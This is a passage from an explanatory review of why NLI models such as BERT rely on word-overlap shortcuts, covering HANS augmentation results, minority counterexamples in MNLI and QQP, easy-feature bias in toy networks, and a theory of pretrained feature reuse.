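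A classifier could produce part of this pattern with a simpler rule, rejecting hypotheses that change the word order without working out who did what. In each of the misleading types that improved strongly in the table, the hypothesis puts the shared words in a different order from the premise. Accuracy stayed low on the misleading passives, which keep the original order. It fell from 100% to 67% on the correct active version of a passive, which changes the order. It also fell more for the entailed relative clause, where the order changes, than for the entailed prepositional phrase, where it doesn't.

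Word order can't explain all of these results, because the models still accepted two thirds of the correct active versions. They also improved from 2% to 50% on inferences such as the one from "The managers heard the secretary resigned" to "The managers heard the secretary", where the words stay in the same order. The augmented models seem to have learned something useful about sentence structure, but these results don't show that they used a full syntactic analysis. Gains were mostly small on the other pairs for the subsequence and constituent heuristics. Overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%, because the models also rejected more hypotheses that did follow from their premises.

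Min and colleagues also tried an alternative, adding pairs of shuffled sentences with random labels to teach the model that scrambled text supports no reliable inference. This did not significantly improve performance on HANS.

### Counterexamples already in the data

McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule in MNLI. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727, perhaps because they matched words differently. They asked whether pretrained models do better on challenge sets because the models learn from this small minority of examples.

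The models were fine-tuned for up to 20 passes over the data, instead of the usual three, and each experiment was repeated with five seeds. The PAWS scores are for question pairs and come from models trained only on QQP.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
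| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining, larger models and more pretraining text all improved performance on HANS. To test whether these gains depended on the minority examples, Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. Most pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS after 6.4% were removed. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. If the percentage refers to the whole training set, it is about 25,000 pairs, so the useful examples probably include many with high but incomplete overlap, not just the 727 with complete overlap.

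The minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base reached its full accuracy on MNLI after about three passes over the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the minority examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned from the minority examples.

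Pretraining brought little or no benefit on PAWS, and Tu and colleagues suggest that PAWS patterns are harder to learn. When they fine-tuned models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but with 11,990 PAWS examples it rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper syntax trees. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on the pattern, as the work on extractability predicts.

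Training on several related datasets at once helped where minority examples were scarce. For BERT-base, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 minority examples from the 364,000 pairs in QQP, PAWS accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The other datasets thus seem to have helped mainly by letting BERT learn more from the few minority examples in QQP.

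### A general preference for easy features

Networks without any language pretraining also rely more on easy features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could detect, and a hard one, which required combining several digits in a non-linear way. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

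Image classifiers behaved similarly. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was much easier to decode from the trained model. Shape was likewise easier to decode than texture. The order was the same before training, so how easily a probe could decode each feature from the untrained model roughly predicted which one the model would favour.

In the networks trained on digits, a probe could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it. BERT, by contrast, already encodes linguistic features before fine-tuning, and many of them remain decodable even if the classifier relies on a shallow feature instead.

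Even when a network predicts two features equally well, the easier one may take up more of its representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to predict an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The easy feature was a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

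Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap disappeared only when Lampinen and colleagues also counted every pattern of the four digits as part of the hard feature. Simple information about words may likewise explain more of the variance in BERT's vectors than syntax does, even where both matter equally for its predictions. The share of variance that a feature explains is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies on it.

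### A theory of feature reuse

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derived mathematically when a network reuses pretrained features. Their model, a diagonal linear network, is far simpler than BERT. It predicts a number by adding up the input features x₁, x₂, …, each multiplied by a coefficient:

f(x) = Σ β_d x_d, with β_d = v_d⁺w_d⁺ − v_d⁻w_d⁻.

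The weights w form the first layer and the weights v form the second. Each coefficient has a positive and a negative pair of weights, so the network can start with all its coefficients at zero. The researchers pretrain the network on one task, keep the size of the first-layer weights, reset the second layer to a fixed value γ, and train the network on another task until it fits that task's data perfectly.

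Many sets of coefficients may fit the new data equally well. The theory proves that training arrives at the set with the lowest total cost. The cost of using feature d depends on a quantity k_d:

√k_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²,

where b_d is the coefficient learned in pretraining, c is the overall size of the initial weights, and λ, between −1 and 1, is higher when the first layer starts with larger weights than the second. A large pretrained coefficient raises k_d, which makes the feature cheaper to use again.

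When the coefficient β_d is small relative to √k_d, the penalty on feature d is about β_d²/(2√k_d). Suppose two features always have the same value in the training data, so any coefficients that sum to 1 fit it. If √k_d is 4 for a feature learned in pretraining and 1 for a new one, the penalty is lowest when their coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2. When the features differ, as they do in a challenge set, the prediction depends mostly on the pretrained one. For larger coefficients, the penalty grows almost in proportion to their size, which favours solutions with few features.

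How much pretraining matters depends on the initial weights. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes. "Rich" learning adapts the features to the task and tends to use few of them, while "lazy" learning mostly keeps them fixed.

| Regime | Favours few features | Favours pretrained features | Works best when the new task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Strongly | No | Different features |
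| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | No | Strongly | The same features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | No | No | – |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Partly | Partly | Some of the pretrained features |

The researchers also prove that a network can't have both preferences at full strength. Starting with relatively small weights in the earlier layers helps a network combine the two. To test this, they pretrained a ResNet, a standard image model, on 98 classes of images and fine-tuned it on two others. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers improved accuracy on new images, as the theory predicted. They also tested Transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face, but they didn't test any language models.

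The calculation of test error assumes random inputs and uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although simulations matched it well. The theory also treats every feature as an input the network can read directly, which is a larger problem for applying it to BERT. Features differ in how much pretraining strengthened them, but none is harder to compute than another. The theory can therefore explain why pretraining on grammar might favour grammatical features, but not why matching words is easier than working out semantic roles.

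### How far this explains BERT on MNLI

In the experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, as in the toy networks, features that were easier to learn needed less support from the training data. But the tasks were much simpler than MNLI. Each had one linguistic feature that determined the label and one competing shallow feature, while MNLI has several shallow cues and no single feature that determines entailment.

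MNLI also offers much weaker evidence against the shortcut than the example with "often", where counterexamples made up 5% of the data. In MNLI they make up 0.07% by McCoy and colleagues' count and 0.19% by Tu and colleagues'. A few hundred consistent swaps of subject and object could therefore add a lot of usable evidence, which helps explain their effect.

None of these studies measured how easily BERT learns word overlap and semantic roles in MNLI itself. Overlap is probably easier, but that is an inference from other tasks. Nor did any of them make syntax easier to extract and then show that the classifier uses it more. Lovering and colleagues suggested testing this by training on an intermediate task. Glavaš and Vulić's parsing experiments come close to that test, and they found no reliable gain on HANS. But they didn't measure whether training on parsing made the relevant syntax easier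 to extract, so their result doesn't refute the hypothesis.

Extractability and evidence also can't predict what a single training run will do. Both were the same for all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, but the models' results on HANS still varied widely. The two factors can at most explain why the average score was low.
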